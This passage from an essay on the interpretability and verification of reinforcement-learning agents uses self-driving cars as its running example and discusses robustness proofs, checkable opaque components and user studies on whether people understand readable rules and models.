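A linear policy shows how this works. Suppose the car brakes whenever the score $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero, where $x$ contains the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. If every pixel can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the score can fall by at most

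$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 28,224 inputs, as in DQN, an average absolute weight of 0.01, and $\varepsilon = 1/255$, the score can fall by at most about 1.1. If the score for the recorded image is 2, the car will brake for every image in the set, which contains far more images than anyone could test. Solvers can calculate similar limits for deep networks layer by layer, but this becomes harder as the networks grow.

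This proof doesn't cover the same pedestrian standing one step to the left, because that changes many pixels a lot. To prove that the car brakes whenever a pedestrian is ahead, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image that shows a pedestrian ahead, which nobody has. If the inputs are named, the condition is easy to write, for example "pedestrian less than 20 metres ahead". But the proof then depends on the object extractor reporting the pedestrian correctly, just as the proof that Bastani and colleagues' Pong tree never loses depends on correct positions for the ball and paddle.

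Meaningful proofs therefore need readable inputs, but the policy itself can be unreadable. Bastani and colleagues treated faster verification as evidence that trees are more interpretable than networks. Kohler and colleagues object that different software verifies the two kinds of model, which makes verification times hard to compare.

Neither testing nor proof can completely replace inspection for an agent that acts on images. Testing can't easily find rare failures, and a proof about driving has to start from an object list that may be wrong. But both can justify some confidence in a component that nobody can read, so inspection doesn't have to provide all of it.

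### People are opaque too

It can seem unfair to demand an agent's real reasons when society manages without them for people. Surgeons operate without anyone inspecting their brains first, and a driving examiner approves a new driver after watching for less than an hour. People's accounts of their own reasons may also be inaccurate.

One reply is that an examiner already knows a lot about how people see and think. Someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will almost certainly stop for one in a red coat, so a short test is good evidence of how they will drive elsewhere. A network, though, may have learned a different rule that happened to give the same results during the test. Another reply is that a fault in a network affects every car that runs it, while a driver's bad habit affects only one. A third is that people can answer questions, and can lose their licence or go to prison.

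These replies justify asking for more evidence about an agent than about a person, but they don't show that the evidence has to come from reading every component. An agent's reasons matter most when people have to predict what it will do in situations the tests didn't cover. Such situations are rare for an agent that sorts parcels in one warehouse but common for one that drives a car.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin and five colleagues discuss the choice between an accurate but opaque robot surgeon and a less accurate human. They call this choice "moot" once someone builds an interpretable robot surgeon, which they see no reason to expect to perform worse than an opaque one. Their evidence is that interpretable networks have matched opaque ones on difficult vision benchmarks. But an agent also has to act on what it sees, and patients and passengers may still face the choice because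 nobody has yet shown that a fully interpretable agent can act from images as well as an opaque one.

### Opaque parts with outputs that people can check

Rudin and colleagues allow exceptions. They say interpretability is probably unnecessary where people can verify or change the result afterwards, such as when a network outlines the chambers of the heart in a medical scan. A doctor can compare the outline with the scan without knowing how the network drew it.

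The same idea separates some opaque parts of an agent from others:

| Opaque part | Example of its output | What people can compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Object extractor | Pedestrian, 25 metres ahead | The camera image or another sensor |
| Transition model | The pedestrian will stay on the pavement | What the pedestrian does next |
| Risk estimate | 5% chance of a collision | How often collisions follow such estimates |
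| Encoder | A list of unnamed numbers | Nothing, unless someone finds out what the numbers mean |
| Policy | Brake | What a good driver would do, but this doesn't reveal the reason |

Rudin and colleagues don't extend their exception to a self-driving car's vision system. They argue that even in a very reliable car, it would be a problem if the vision system caused a crash and nobody could find out why it failed. A doctor also has time to correct an outline before treating the patient, but no one can check a list of objects several times a second in a moving car. Engineers can measure the error rate in advance by comparing such lists with recorded images, but this doesn't catch errors while the car is driving.

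A second sensor can check the list while the car is moving, but only if it doesn't fail at the same times. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 0.1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in fog, and 1% of encounters happen in fog. Each sensor misses about 0.2% of pedestrians overall. Because both miss more pedestrians in fog, they miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 encounters, even if their errors are independent within each type of weather. If their errors were independent overall, this would happen about once in 250,000 encounters.

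Checking the extractor's list of named values isn't enough if the policy also receives other information from the extractor. Concept leakage can cause this even when every named value is accurate. An opaque extractor is therefore acceptable only if a person or device can check its output in time and nothing else reaches the policy.

When both conditions hold and the rest of the agent is readable, people can see why the agent acted on the list it received, but not why the extractor got the list wrong. An opaque policy is a more serious problem because people can't see the reason for the action.

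### Do people understand the rules they can read?

The argument for full interpretability also depends on the assumption that people will understand a component once they can read it. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this assumption for signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about behaviour over time, such as "always avoid the red agents" or "eventually reach the flag". They first reviewed 25 papers that claimed such rules were interpretable to humans and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

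Siu and colleagues then recruited 62 adults, some of them familiar with formal methods. Each person saw 30 cases from a grid-based game of capture the flag, in which the blue team had to avoid the red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. They had to decide whether a set of rules guaranteed a win for blue, allowed a plan that would lose, or was impossible to satisfy. The rules appeared as formulas, indented English or decision trees.

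On average, participants answered 45% of the cases correctly. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%. The rules guaranteed a win in half of the 60 cases that Siu and colleagues had prepared, so someone who approved every case without reading it would score 50% on average.

People also tended to make the more dangerous kind of error. They were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win, but usually wrong when the rules allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped after finding one winning plan. For example, the rules "reach the flag within 20 steps" and "always avoid the red agents" allow a winning plan, but also one in which blue never brings the flag home.

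Neither the format nor the length of the rules made a significant difference, although all the rules were fairly short (17 to 49 symbols). Participants who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 most familiar with them were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

The participants were new to the task, and a mistake cost them less than a dollar. The rules they judged also allowed many different plans, whereas a deterministic policy allows only one action in each state, which makes a single decision easier to trace. But someone who has to approve a policy in advance faces the same difficulty as the participants, because finding one situation in which the policy works isn't enough.

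### When a clear model makes mistakes harder to notice

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied whether a transparent model helps people notice its errors. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw the model's coefficients and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments.

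In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight features.

The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't, although the coefficients showed where the error came from. A second experiment, with lower prices, gave the same result. For a less unusual apartment with two bathrooms, the two groups' corrections didn't differ significantly in either experiment.

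Two further experiments suggest that the problem was too much information at once. In one, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than participants had in the earlier experiments. In the other, a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of the clear model essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested members of the public on house prices, so the effect may be larger or smaller for engineers who inspect an agent. But the finding shows that predicting a model's output and spotting its errors are different skills.

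### Tests with reinforcement learning agents

A few studies have tested how well people understand an agent's policy. In *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023) asked 231 people to predict the actions of a simulated self-driving car on a highway, before and after reading a description of its policy. The description was a decision tree, a program, or one of two plain-text versions, all generated from the same kind of tree. People understood the car's decisions significantly better with the tree, but rated the text as significantly more usable. Asking users which explanation they prefer is therefore a poor way to find out which they understand best. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), which appears to report the same study, adds that the program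 often confused people with little programming experience.

Finding the cause of a failure may be harder than predicting an action. *ACTER* (2024) describes a study in which people saw simulated car crashes along with sequences of actions that would have changed the outcome. These explanations didn't help non-experts diagnose or correct the failures.

People also need a way to test their understanding of an agent. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) compares a tool that selects videos of an agent with one that lets users request particular kinds of behaviour. Four out of five people who watched the selected videos correctly guessed what triggered a behaviour, compared with two out of eight who used the interactive tool. But three people in the first group became less confident because they couldn't find videos to check their guess. One said that even 100 videos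 wouldn't help "because I need to refute". Five people using the interactive tool found the right trigger at some point, and four of them were able to confirm it. The groups were very small, so these results are weak evidence, but the comment describes a real limitation of watching an agent.

In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Qian and colleagues, 50 people traced a decision tree with unnamed inputs. The four questions they answered give values for features 2, 4 and 12, which match the tree in Qian and Zhao's earlier paper, but the tree printed in the newer paper starts with feature 13, for which the questions give no value. Participants also rated how much they trusted the tree's decisions, although they couldn't know what any of its features meant.

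User studies are expensive, and most research on readable policies relies on substitutes such as tree size. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that only user studies can show whether their pruned trees are easier to understand. Some researchers in explainable AI now use language models in place of human readers. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation, so a correct prediction doesn't prove that the explanation was useful.

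Together, the studies weaken the case for relying on inspection alone, even for a fully interpretable agent, but they also suggest better ways to inspect one. Reviewers could write down what the agent should do before they read what it will do. Siu and colleagues propose showing people examples of the behaviour alongside the rules, and asking them which of several sets of rules is valid instead of asking them to approve one. A solver can search for counterexamples, which people tend not to do.

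### What people can infer from a partly readable agent

How much people can learn from a partly readable agent depends on which part they can read:

| What people can read | What they can infer | What they can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| The policy, but not the object extractor | What the agent will do if its object list is correct | When the list will be wrong |
| The object list, but not the policy | What the agent had detected when it acted, if the list is all the policy receives | Which objects affected the action |
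| The reward function | What training encouraged | What the agent learned to do |
| The choice of skill, as in NEXUS | Which task the agent is working on | Which move it will make next |

Some readable rules support stronger conclusions because they limit an opaque network's decisions instead of delegating decisions to it. Suppose a network chooses a car's speed, and a simple program caps that speed at 30 km/h near a school. If the program has the right location and speed limit, it will block any higher speed there, whatever the network has learned. The rule doesn't show whether the network will choose a sensible speed below the limit.

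People can also draw conclusions from what an agent's policy doesn't receive. If the colour of a pedestrian's coat never reaches the policy, and no other variable carries information about it, the policy can't use it when deciding whether to brake. But the colour may still affect whether the extractor detects the pedestrian.

A readable policy can't compensate for errors of that kind. Suppose a car's rule is to brake for every pedestrian on the object list, and in tests the extractor lists 99.9% of pedestrians. The car still fails to brake for one pedestrian in 1,000, and nobody can tell from the rule which one. If one pedestrian in 500 is pushing a bicycle, and half of the missed pedestrians are pushing bicycles, the extractor misses a quarter of all pedestrians with bicycles.
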